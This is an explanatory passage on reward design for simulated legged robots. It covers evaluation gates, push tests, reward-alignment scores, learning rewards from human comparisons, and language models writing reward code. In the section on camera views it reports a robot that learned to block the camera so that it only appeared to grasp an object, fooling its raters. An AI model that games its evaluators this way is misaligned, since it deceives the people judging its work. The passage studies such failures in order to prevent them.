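The average had diluted one large error across ten joints and the whole length of the motion. Suppose one of $n$ joints misses its target by $e^*$ during a fraction $\rho$ of the motion, and no other error exceeds $\epsilon$. The average error $\bar e$ then satisfies

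$$\bar e \;\le\; \frac{\rho\, e^*}{n} + \epsilon$$

For this leg lift, $n$ was 10 and $\rho$ about 0.3, so the hip added only 0.3 × 1.03 ÷ 10 = 0.03 radians to the average. A gate with threshold $\tau$ is certain to accept any miss smaller than

$$\frac{n\,(\tau - \epsilon)}{\rho}$$

If the other errors stay below 0.04 radians, this comes to 7 radians, which is more than a full turn. No hip error can be that large, so the gate could not have rejected a failed lift.

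A rule against falling didn't help either, because a robot with both feet on the ground doesn't fall. Bora proposes checking the largest error among the joints that should move, and whether the lifted foot leaves the ground. The program should also record how often the gate rejects anything, because passing a gate that has never rejected anything is no evidence of skill.

The leg lift also shows that trial and error can miss the real fault, which here was in the reference motion rather than the reward. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting positions and the exploration. Each affected the quantity it targeted, but none got the robot onto one leg. The reference motion placed the robot's centre of mass 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot, where it could not balance. Tilting the supporting leg by 20 degrees reduced the offset to 2 centimetres. The robot could then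 hold its foot clear of the ground by following the corrected motion, without any learned correction.

Random exploration distorted another measurement. The training log recorded the lifted foot at 61% to 69% of its target height, but the policy didn't lift the foot at all when it ran without random variation in its actions. The variation had been tipping the foot onto its toe, which raised the foot's centre of mass. To find out what the finished policy does, an engineer has to test it with this randomness switched off.

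### A push test that caught every robot in step

The results of Bora's first push test made no sense. A sideways push of 0.5 metres per second knocked over 88% of the robots, while a push of 2.0 metres per second from the same side knocked over only 50%.

The test program had reset all the robots together, waited for a fixed time and then pushed them all at once. They were walking in step, so the push reached every robot at the same point in its stride. How easily a walking robot falls depends on that point, for instance on which foot is carrying its weight. If $p(m \mid \varphi)$ is the chance that a push of strength $m$ at point $\varphi$ of the stride causes a fall, the engineer wants the average over a whole stride of duration $P$:

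$$\bar p(m) = \frac{1}{P}\int_0^P p(m \mid \varphi)\, d\varphi$$

The synchronised test measures $p(m \mid \varphi_0)$ for a single point $\varphi_0$. Adding more robots only makes that number more precise.

Bora corrected the test by pushing each robot at a random time within a one-second window, which is longer than one step cycle. The results, averaged over four directions, now made sense.

| Share of robots that fell | Push of 0.5 m/s | Push of 1.0 m/s | Push of 1.5 m/s | Push of 2.0 m/s |
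|---|---|---|---|---|
| While walking | 3% | 27% | 35% | 47% |
| While standing | 10% | 38% | 44% | 62% |

An apparent difference between the robot's left and right sides also disappeared. The reason the weaker push had done more damage in the first test is less clear. A stronger push should normally do more damage at the same point in the stride, so the two pushes may have hit the robots at different points.

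The policy was trained with pushes of up to 0.5 metres per second and could handle them well. An engineer who believed the 88% might have spent days changing the reward to fix a weakness that barely existed. Although Bora tested only one simulated robot, the arithmetic of averages and the problem of synchronised timing apply to any similar test.

### Checking the order before training

A designer can catch some mistakes without training a policy by calculating the return of a few behaviours and checking that the better ones score higher. Knox and colleagues did this for nine published driving rewards. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher return.

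Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash before its expected return fell below that of staying parked. Even under the strictest reward, that crash rate was about 2,000 times their rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, which real-world standards don't fit. A designer might also keep the crash penalty low on purpose, because a heavy one can teach an unskilled policy never to move. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, much as Seo and colleagues did with their humanoids.

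Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this kind of check into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks several behaviours, the reward function ranks the same behaviours by their returns, and the score measures how well the two rankings agree:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the score if the behaviours being compared start from the same situations and continue indefinitely.

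Suppose a driving reward gives 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that completes 90% of its trips safely and crashes on the rest has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked. Most people would rank staying parked above this car, but their ranking would match the reward's on the other five pairs of these four outcomes. The score is the number of matching pairs minus the number of mismatched pairs, divided by the total, which gives (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67.

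That score sounds fairly good, even though the reward favours crashing on one trip in ten. The score gives every pair the same weight, so a designer should check which pairs disagree, not just the total. It also covers only the behaviours in the ranking, and training might produce one that nobody thought to include, such as walking with a twisted waist. To reduce this risk, Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking behaviours that differ widely, for example from policies partly trained on different rewards.

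In a test of the score, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for the same food-and-water grid. Without the score, they picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time. With it they did so 93% of the time, or 95% if they also saw a plot of the two rankings. They also found the task less demanding with the score. However, the ranking of 12 behaviours that stood in for an expert's came from the task metric, which the researchers also used to judge the trained policies. Real human rankings contain mistakes and take time to make, and the study did not count that time.

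In a more realistic follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should touch down between two flags. One of the researchers had marked the better landing in pairs of clips, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. All 11 could see the return that their current weights gave each clip, and six also saw the score.

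Policies trained on rewards from participants who saw the score landed on the pad in 63% of trials, compared with 20% for the other group. Participants who saw the score also reported a workload about 30% lower. The groups were tiny, and the spread of results suggests that one of the five people without the score succeeded almost completely while the other four failed. Still, it is interesting that the score helped, since it only summarised returns that both groups could already see.

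The score didn't save participants much work, as they changed their weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues then had a program choose the weights by maximising a smooth version of the score over all 148 labelled pairs. The resulting reward reached a success rate of 70%, compared with 100% for the reward that comes with Lunar Lander.

### Choosing the next test

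All these checks depend on testing the right situations. The participant's reward for the grid would have passed a test with food three steps away but failed one with food nine steps away. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a method that proposes the next situation for the designer to examine.

Suppose a designer tunes a driving reward on an empty road. The weight for keeping clear of obstacles has no effect there, so the chosen value reveals little about what the designer wants. The method therefore treats the designer's weights as evidence about the true ones. In a single environment, it assumes that the probability of choosing weights $\tilde w$ when the true weights are $w^*$ follows

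$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\, R_{w^*}(\xi_{\tilde w})\big)$$

where $\xi_{\tilde w}$ is the best behaviour under the chosen weights, $R_{w^*}$ is its return under the true ones, and $\beta$ sets how reliable the designer is. Many different true weights may fit the designer's choice about equally well. The method looks for an environment where the designer's next revision should narrow them down the most, which is usually one where they lead to different behaviour.

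He and Dragan tested this with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards for a simplified car that had to merge into the left lane. Over four rounds, the experts revised their rewards for roads chosen by the method, at random or from a list of the most crowded ones. In new environments, rewards designed with the method caused the fewest violations, such as collisions, stopping and leaving the road. Crowded roads were less useful, probably because the experts had already dealt with that kind of difficulty. Some of the method's roads also exposed near misses that broke none of the seven rules, so a program that only counted violations would not have detected them.

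The experiment used a planner that could quickly calculate how the car would drive under any reward weights. A learned walking policy needs a separate training run for each candidate set of weights. With 100 candidates at 20 minutes each, the designer would wait about 33 hours for the method to propose the next terrain.

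## What does human feedback add, and where does it fail?

Instead of writing a reward formula by hand, a designer can train a neural network to learn one from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that this works for fairly complicated simulated robots, and later researchers treat their design as the standard one. People who couldn't write a reward function can still use this method, because they don't have to choose terms or weights. But they see only a small sample of the robot's behaviour, and only what a camera can show.

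### From comparisons to a reward

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the policy practises in the simulator, and an ordinary learning algorithm adjusts it to increase its return, using rewards from a learned model instead of a written formula. In the second, a program shows a person pairs of short clips from this practice, and the person picks the better clip, calls a tie or declines to judge. In the third, another program trains the reward model on all the answers so far. The policy then practises under the updated model and produces new behaviour for the next clips.

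The reward model scores every time step, but the person judges a whole clip. To connect the two, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. Let $\hat R(A)$ be the sum of the model's rewards over clip $A$. The predicted probability that the person prefers $A$ to $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(A) - \hat R(B))}}$$

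Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

Suppose clip $A$ shows a four-legged robot trotting cleanly, and clip $B$ shows it moving slightly faster while dragging a leg. An early reward model might give $A$ a total of 1 point and $B$ a total of 2, so it predicts that the person will prefer $A$ with probability

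$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1-2)}} = 0.27$$

The person picks $A$. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave this answer, $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$. Training reduces the loss by changing the network so that $A$'s total rises and $B$'s falls. If the totals become 3 and 1, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. Training uses all the answers together, so the network ends up with rewards that fit most of them.

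A single answer doesn't show which part of the clip mattered. The robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 time steps, and the network has to learn from hundreds of answers what the preferred clips have in common. Asking about single frames would remove this ambiguity, but Christiano and colleagues found that they would have needed many more comparisons for the same results. With very short clips, people spend most of their time working out what is going on.

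People also make mistakes, and a single one can distort the whole model. If two clips' totals differ by 10 points and the rater picks the wrong clip, the formula gives a loss of 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which keeps the probability of any answer from falling below 5% and the loss from exceeding about 3.

The formula uses only the difference between two totals, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change its predictions for clips of equal length. Comparing such clips therefore can't show whether an extra second of staying upright should increase the total reward or reduce it. This would matter if falls ended an episode, but Christiano and colleagues had removed that rule.

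### The same robots under both signals

Christiano and colleagues first tried the method on eight simulated robot tasks that already had a reward function. They hid this reward from the robot and used it to measure the results. With 700 comparisons, the policies came close to those trained on the hidden reward. When a program answered according to the hidden reward, 1,400 comparisons gave slightly better results than training on that reward directly. This may be because the learned model also rewards behaviour that usually comes just before success, which makes the task easier to learn.

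Answers from people ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, although each human result came from a single training run. The raters followed instructions rather than their own taste. For Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break ties by its height. They were applying by eye a simple rule that a formula can apply exactly. These experiments show that comparisons can communicate a goal, but mostly don't show that people add anything to it.

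Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, was an exception, as human answers worked clearly better there than the program's. The raters' instructions put standing upright first, so they considered speed only when both robots were upright or neither was. The hidden reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. In a weighted sum, enough speed can make up for poor posture. The improvement may therefore have come from the order of priorities, which a designer could also write into a formula, for example with a much larger bonus.

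A backflip is a better test, because it is easy to recognise and hard to define. Hopper learned to do one after another, landing upright each time, from about 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. The researchers also wrote a reward function for the same trick, which took them two hours. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same project, the written reward succeeded but produced a much less elegant flip. The post prints the formula as a few lines of code, which amount to

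$$r = \omega\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,p + 0.05\,b)$$

Going by the names in the code, $\omega$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ is the robot's height, and $b$ is its backward speed along the ground. The code computes $p$ by multiplying each joint's motor command by the joint's speed and adding up the results. If the command is a torque, $p$ is the mechanical power of the motors.

The reward multiplies its other terms by rotation, so a high jump without rotation earns nothing. Over one full turn, $\omega$ adds up to the same total whether the robot turns quickly or slowly, so the robot earns more by completing more flips, not by spinning faster within one flip.

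The height term rewards flipping in the air only slightly more than rolling on the ground. If $p$ and $b$ are zero, the bracket is 1.36 at a height of 1.2 metres and 1.09 at 0.3 metres, so a robot that could roll along the ground at the same rotation speed would still earn 80% of the reward. The power term is unusual because it rewards effort, presumably to get a strong take-off, whereas walking rewards normally penalise it. The last term adds a small reward for moving backward during the turn.

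The formula has no term for landing on the foot or for the robot's posture in the air. A good landing helps only because the robot can't start another flip without one. The formula would also reward rotating forward if the motors braked hard enough to make the bracket negative. OpenAI doesn't report that this happened, but experts spent two hours on this short formula and still left these gaps.

Human comparisons did worse in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (Gandhi, Oates and colleagues, 2019). A policy trained on the written formula did two flips in eight seconds, while one trained on 350 comparisons did only one. The study used fewer than half as many comparisons as Christiano and colleagues, and its goal was as many flips as possible rather than a graceful one. A third policy, trained on human ratings of how closely the robot matched a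 video, also did two flips but scored only about a sixth as many points under the written formula as the first policy, so the formula's score is evidently a poor measure of how many flips the robot does.

Neither study included enough policies to settle which signal teaches a better backflip. The number of comparisons needed also varies. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) taught Hopper a backflip with only 50. Before anyone compared clips, the robot explored on its own, rewarded for reaching situations unlike those it had already visited. The first clips then showed varied movements instead of random twitching, which made each comparison more useful. Whenever the reward model changed, the program also rescored all the stored experience so the policy could learn from it again.

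Lee and colleagues also trained Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, on the reward function that comes with its benchmark. It learned to walk on one leg and still reached the maximum score. When they trained it using 200 human comparisons instead, it walked on both legs.

No other gait could have scored higher than Walker's one-legged gait, so the search can't have got stuck. The written reward gave the same score to walking on one leg or two, but the raters preferred two. A designer who had seen the one-legged gait could have added a term to penalise it and trained again. The raters didn't have to work out that term or foresee the need for it. They could object to a fault as soon as it appeared in a clip, which is the main thing a person adds during training.

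The evidence for this is still thin, because the researchers judged the two gaits themselves from video, without independent ratings or tests of robustness. Comparisons also don't lead to natural movement by themselves, since they produce the gait the rater wants, whether or not it is sensible. Christiano and colleagues used 800 comparisons to deliberately teach the two-legged runner Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg.

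### What the camera leaves out

A robot trained on human comparisons can exploit the rater's view, just as it can exploit a written reward. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters couldn't judge depth from that angle. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

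This is reward hacking with the camera image as the proxy. Nothing in the training distinguished a real grasp from one that looked real, so the policy learned whichever was easier. As with a flawed written reward, somebody had to notice the fault and work out what was missing, and the white lines fixed only that one fault.

Other quantities don't appear in an image. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties from their hidden rewards because a rater can't see a torque. That was fair for their experiment, but torque matters a great deal on a physical robot. A rater might dislike the look of Bora's twisted waist, but no video would show its motor overheating. A designer can keep a written torque penalty and add the learned reward to it, but someone then has to choose the weight between the two, which brings back some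 of the tuning that comparisons were meant to avoid.

Slow faults are also hard to see. If Bora's humanoid drifted at 0.02 metres per second when it should have stood still, it would move only 3 centimetres in a 1.5-second clip. Most people comparing that clip with one of a robot standing perfectly still would probably call it a tie. Because the simulator measures speed exactly, Bora could use a linear penalty to make the written reward more sensitive to slow drift, but could not make human raters more sensitive in the same way.

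Longer clips would help with drift but take longer to judge. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest length at which judging time grew roughly in line with clip length. They also told raters to judge only what they saw in the clip. This is sensible, but raters may miss a coming fall because a robot can look fine for a second and a half before it falls.

### Between one answer and the next

Between questions, a learned reward model is a reward function with nobody watching, much like a written one. While Hopper learned to backflip, the policy collected about 70 hours of experience in less than an hour of real time. Spread over 900 comparisons, that is

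70 × 3,600 ÷ 900 = 280 seconds

or nearly five minutes of movement for each answer. The clips themselves covered about 45 minutes, roughly 1% of the total. The network scored the rest on its own.

Faster simulators produce more movement between a human rater's answers. Even if a rater answered every four seconds during ANYmal's training, about 2.7 hours of simulated movement would pass between answers.

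The reward model is most reliable for behaviour that resembles the clips people have judged. But training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, including movements that no clip has shown, and the model may extrapolate scores for these that are far too high. If people keep judging new clips, this error tends to be corrected, because the overrated movement becomes common enough to appear in the clips, the raters mark it down and its score falls.

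Christiano and colleagues tested what happens without this correction by collecting all the comparisons at the start, and the resulting policies performed poorly. In Pong, a video game similar to table tennis, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the goal. Training to maximise that reward produced a program that had learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

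Even their normal schedule asked fewer questions as training went on. A quarter of the robot comparisons showed an untrained policy moving at random. After $T$ time steps of training, the rate of questions was proportional to

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000}$$

The rate of requests for human feedback fell to half its initial value after 2 million steps and to a tenth after 18 million. This makes sense if the behaviour changes most early in training, but it is riskier if a fault appears late, as some did in the experiments by Pan and colleagues.

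Asking people about the clips where the reward model is least certain can make better use of scarce answers. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and showed people the pairs on which the three disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Lee and colleagues found that similar methods helped with a four-legged robot but made no difference for Walker or Half-Cheetah. Disagreement can also miss errors, because three models trained on much the same clips can all be wrong in the same way.

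### Comparisons on physical robots

All of these results come from simulation. On physical legged robots, researchers have used comparisons more modestly, to choose a few controller settings.

Tucker, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-Based Learning for User-Guided HZD Gait Generation on Bipedal Walking Robots*, used human preferences to tune the gait of AMBER-3M, a two-legged robot that walks in a single plane. Engineers usually spend a long time tuning such a robot by hand, because a gait that is stable in the model may fail on the hardware. Tucker and colleagues reduced the problem to five settings: walking speed, step length, the height of the swinging foot, the point in the stride where that height applies, and how fast the foot comes down. The allowed values gave 7,840 combinations.

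For each combination of settings tried, an optimiser computed a gait from a physics model, and the robot walked with it. The operator watched two gaits and said which was better. A statistical model then estimated how much the operator would like other settings, using a formula closely related to Bradley–Terry, and proposed the next two. The robot walked stably after fewer than 50 rounds, so the operator compared fewer than 100 gaits, or little more than 1% of the combinations.

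In a second experiment, they added springs to the robot's legs without including them in the model or the controller. The operator's comparisons still led to robust walking. The operator was watching the real robot, so every judgement reflected the springs' effect. A reward computed in a simulator can't account for anything the simulator leaves out. The same group had earlier tuned walking exoskeletons by having the wearer compare gaits. The wearer can also judge comfort, which is even harder to put into a formula than how natural a gait is.

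Unlike AMBER-3M, a more recent experiment used a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025) first trained one policy in simulation for Pupper v3, a small four-legged robot. The policy learned to follow five settings: a speed, a body pitch and three numbers that select trotting, pacing or bounding. A written reward scored how well the robot matched them.

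Once the policy is trained, a user describes a style such as "playful", and a language model suggests four combinations of settings. The user watches the robot try them and ranks the results. A ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons, and the program creates many more by cutting the movements into shorter pieces and assuming the same preferences hold for them. It then uses the Bradley–Terry formula to find the five settings that best explain the ranking. The policy doesn't change, so the robot can use the new settings straight away.

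Clark and colleagues compared this with several other methods, including one in which the user ranked four randomly chosen combinations. In a study with 11 people who watched videos, participants preferred the new method about 76% of the time. The figure was about the same in a second study, where five people described and ranked behaviours of their own. These five rated the new method 5.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.0 for ranking random combinations. Both methods used four ranked candidates, so the difference came from better candidates, not more feedback.

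Four rankings are enough because the user has little left to decide. The robot had already learned to walk from the written reward, and users only chose among gaits the policy could already produce. If the robot dragged a leg in every gait, no ranking could remove the fault. These experiments are good evidence that ordinary users can adjust a walking robot quickly, but they don't show whether human comparisons could replace the written reward.

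### Cost, consistency and coverage

How long a comparison takes depends on who makes it. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured 8.7 comparisons per minute in a study with 20 participants, or about seven seconds each. At that speed, judging everything that Bora's humanoid did in training would take nearly a year of continuous work, compared with 205 days at the pace of Christiano and colleagues' raters.

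White and colleagues also tested a simpler question, in which people see one clip and rate it as good or bad. Participants found this less demanding than comparing clips, but rating covered only 14.0 clips per minute, against 17.4 for comparisons, which cover two clips each. The stronger argument for ratings is that people can mark both clips as bad. In a comparison, they may prefer one of two terrible gaits, and their answer doesn't show how poor it is.

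The results depended heavily on who gave the feedback. Seven participants taught Half-Cheetah to run, once with ratings and once with comparisons. Most of the policies ended with a reward above 20, but one trained on ratings ended below −10. White and colleagues suspect that some participants didn't understand the task. Feedback from one of the researchers worked better than feedback from the participants. White and colleagues also report separate averages for the three best participants in each task, which look more favourable. Anyone who hires raters has to plan for the worst ones or find a way to detect them. A written formula gives the same movement the same score every time, although the formula may be wrong.

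Experts also make mistakes. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked ten people with experience in reinforcement learning to teach Hopper to move forward. Although the rule they had to apply was simple, 12.8% of their ordinary comparisons contradicted the known reward.

The study tested a faster way to collect preferences. The program sorts clips into clusters of similar behaviour, and the user compares one group with another, so each answer produces preferences for several pairs of clips. In the same 21 minutes, participants gave 86.7% more preferences with this method, and the error rate fell to 10.8%. They found it more useful but harder to use. Seven of the ten got a better policy from it, and the average reward rose from 648 to 1,043, but with so few participants that difference wasn't statistically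 significant. The larger improvement in the paper's summary, 69%, comes from simulated raters.

Kompatscher and colleagues also used their method to teach Hopper a double backflip, with 1,032 preferences given in 34 minutes. Kim and colleagues had managed this only when the reward model had a memory, whereas the newer system's small networks apparently had none. Kim and colleagues used only 300 preferences, which may explain the difference. Alternatively, Hopper's speed or height may differ enough between the two rotations for a network without memory to tell them apart. Either way, memory may be less essential for this trick than the earlier experiment suggested.

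More answers help only if they cover different behaviours. Kompatscher and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to walk that keeps falling over. If people only tell it that standing is better than lying down, it will learn to stand still. People also need to compare crawling forward with lying still, so that the reward model learns to reward forward movement. In simulations with the same number of preferences for each method, groups selected by a program gave worse results than ordinary pairs. Simulated users who chose comparisons across the whole range from bad to good gave the best results, but their advantage over ordinary pairs was not quite statistically significant.

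For a walking robot, that range also includes different ground, speeds and disturbances. A hundred comparisons of a robot on a flat floor contain little information about how it should climb stairs. A written reward term for speed applies on stairs too, even if nobody has watched the robot there. This can be a drawback. ANYmal was also penalised for vertical speed on stairs, but a rater who saw it climb would probably not have penalised it for moving upward.

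## Can a language or vision model replace the human evaluator?

Human raters are slow, sometimes contradict themselves and see only a small share of what a robot does. Large language models work much faster and can write computer code, so researchers have tried giving them the designer's job of writing the reward function and judging the behaviour it produces. Language models now do much of the writing, but most of these systems still use a score that people wrote to judge the behaviour.

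### One cycle of Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had the language model GPT-4 write reward functions for 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Their system, Eureka, repeats one cycle:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward. The code shows which quantities a reward can use.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions as code.
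3. A standard learning algorithm trains a policy on each one that runs.
4. A program measures every policy with the task metric and keeps the reward whose policy did best.
5. The program also summarises how each reward term and the task metric changed during training. GPT-4 receives this summary with the winning code and writes 16 revised versions.

A search lasts five rounds, so it can train up to 80 policies. Rewards from the same round can produce policies with very different success rates. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows a round with eight candidate rewards for teaching a robot arm to press a button. The best reward produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

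Eureka automates writing reward functions, but it chooses among them using a task metric that people wrote beforehand. For the 20 tasks that use two robot hands, that metric was a simple test of success or failure.

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of the 29 tasks. That figure seems to include ties, because it matches their count of 24 tasks where Eureka did better or equally well. The comparison used the same metric that had selected Eureka's rewards, and the experts may have cared about things that metric leaves out, such as smooth movement. On the other hand, the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards, which gave the experts an advantage.

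### A person's comments and a safety instruction

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a task metric may not match what people want. They therefore had GPT-4 revise the reward for teaching a simulated humanoid to run, using a person's written comments instead of the automatic summary. Twenty people then compared videos of this humanoid and one trained on Eureka's best original reward. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments, which ran a bit slower but had a steadier gait.

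All 20 people judged the same two policies, so the result shows that comments can help but doesn't measure how often. It also shows that when a language model writes the reward, the policy with the higher score may not have the better gait. The person commenting didn't need to know how to program, only how to describe what was wrong.

The metric causes a similar problem on hardware. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) point out in *DrEureka* that a simulated robot can often score higher by overworking its motors or moving unnaturally. Suppose the task metric is speed, and a policy trained with a torque penalty runs at 2.2 metres per second while one trained without it runs at 2.5. The search keeps the reward without the penalty and starts the next round from that reward.

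DrEureka adds a safety instruction to the prompt, asking for stable and smooth movement. The language model then includes safety terms from the start and can balance them against the rest of the reward. An engineer who adds a safety penalty afterwards may make it too large and end up with a robot that barely moves.

The instruction changes the pool of candidate rewards, but selection still depends on the task metric. If all 16 candidates have torque penalties, the policy trained with the weakest penalty may still run fastest. The instruction makes rewards that allow reckless behaviour less common, but does not remove their advantage in selection.

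DrEureka also has the language model choose how much to vary friction, mass and other physical properties during training, a technique called domain randomization. On a physical Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, the resulting policies ran 34% faster and travelled 20% farther than policies from a human-designed setup. The setups differed in both reward and randomization, so the gain can't be credited to the reward alone. The simulation couldn't identify the best randomization, so DrEureka had to compare the final policies on the real robot.

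### Reward code that runs but doesn't teach

Eureka can tolerate bad rewards because it tests every candidate. In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that write a complete training setup without comparing candidates in this way. The agents could revise their code up to five times using feedback from running it.

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote code that ran in nine of ten trials each for the four-legged Ant and a humanoid, but none of these trials produced a policy that met the success criteria. Codex, running GPT-5.2, succeeded in four trials with Ant and one with the humanoid.

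Je-Gal and colleagues inspected failed rewards and found several that made forward speed count only when the robot already had good posture. One humanoid reward began

$$r = 3.5\,\tanh(v^+)\,q_{\text{up}}\,q_{\text{head}} + 1.0\,q_{\text{up}} + 0.8\,q_{\text{head}} + 0.5\,q_{\text{height}} - 0.8\,|v_z| - \dots$$

where $v^+$ is forward speed, counted as zero if the robot moves backward, and $v_z$ is vertical speed. The three $q$ factors score how upright the robot is, whether it faces the right way and how high its body is. The omitted terms subtract points for hopping, a low body and falling.

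Suppose each $q$ runs from 0 to 1, and an untrained robot lurches forward at 0.2 metres per second with $q_{\text{up}} = 0.5$ and $q_{\text{head}} = 0.7$. The speed term gives it

$$3.5 \times \tanh(0.2) \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.24$$

If the robot's body bobs at 0.3 metres per second, the vertical penalty is also 0.24, which cancels the entire gain. The formula makes the reward for walking depend on posture, but it also rewards posture when the robot isn't walking. A robot that stands still with perfect posture earns 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.3 points per step.

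This is almost the opposite of reward hacking, because a robot that walked well would score highest, but an untrained robot gets too little reward to discover how. Multiplying speed by posture doesn't always prevent learning, since HumanoidBench's walking reward does it too. The researchers' system kept forward speed as a separate term and succeeded in nine of ten trials with Ant and four of ten with the humanoid. That system also differed from the coding agents in many other ways, so the results don't show how much of the failure came from multiplying.

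Some other faults came from reward terms that conflicted with termination conditions. One humanoid setup ended the episode if any part of the robot except a foot touched something with more than 10 newtons of force, about the weight of one kilogram. The robot could therefore never practise catching itself with a hand.

Language models also have trouble prescribing gaits. For the simulated robot Barkour, Atasever and colleagues compared reward code from GPT-5.5 with rewards built from temporal rules, such as keeping the torso level throughout a time window. Language models proposed some of these rules, and recordings of expert policies supplied the numbers. When the prompt prescribed a gait for each speed, the policy trained on GPT-5.5's reward code failed in every trial at 1.9 metres per second or faster. The policy trained on rules proposed by Qwen 3.6 followed every command but missed several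 slower gaits. Rules written by people gave the most consistent results.

### Six methods under the same conditions

Many research groups have proposed improvements to Eureka, but tested them with different language models, tasks and amounts of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* implements 14 published methods in one software framework, BIRD, and compares six of them.

| Method | How it searches | What ranks the candidates |
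|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Revises the best reward so far | Score |
| REvolve | Mutates and combines rewards in several separate populations | Score |
| RF-Agent | Explores a branching tree of revisions | Score |
| R* | Swaps terms between rewards and refits their numbers | Score |
| CARD | Writes one reward per round and screens it before training | Nothing |
| RDA | Revises the best reward so far | A vision-language model |

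A vision-language model takes images as well as text. For RDA, it uses pictures of the robot to rate how fully the policy completed the task. CARD gives the language model the score as feedback but does not use it for ranking. The original REvolve used human preferences, but the version in the comparison used a score instead.

Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards and was also RDA's judge. Every method except CARD trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight candidates. The 21 tasks came from four collections: Meta-World, where a robot arm does tasks such as opening drawers; Gym MuJoCo, which includes Hopper; Assistax, where a robot cares for a patient; and HumanoidBench.

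REvolve did best in every collection except HumanoidBench, where RDA beat it. The differences among the remaining methods were too small or inconsistent to rank them. CARD used about a tenth of the training and did worse, but by less than the researchers had expected.

Later rounds brought smaller gains. The researchers think this is because most rewards are weighted sums, and revisions mainly adjust the weights. The revised rewards also didn't become more like the benchmarks' human-written rewards. In Meta-World, the measured difference between the two shrank significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task, and grew in ten. A reward's similarity to the human-written one hardly predicted its policy's score.

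The study then switched 30 design choices on one at a time, using nine tasks and three of the methods. Only four clearly helped:

- evaluating the policy from the point in training where it scored highest on its own reward, instead of the final policy
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking the candidates by task success
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its work

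With 30 tests, chance alone might make about one choice look helpful, so the list is fairly believable. Several plausible ideas had no clear benefit, including tips on reward engineering and asking the vision-language model to judge the same behaviour repeatedly.

Feedback on individual reward terms didn't clearly help either. In 2023, by contrast, removing it from Eureka lowered the average score on nine tasks by 28.6%. The newer language model may benefit less from this feedback, or the effect may depend on the tasks. The newer study did not vary the language model, so its results don't distinguish between these explanations.

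### When a vision model picks the winner

The researchers used the study to build two methods, ERA-U and ERA-S. They started from RDA and tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks, using only the vision-language model's ratings to choose between rewards within each search. The last configuration became ERA-U. ERA-S differs only in one setting, which ranks the candidates by a score instead of using the vision-language model.

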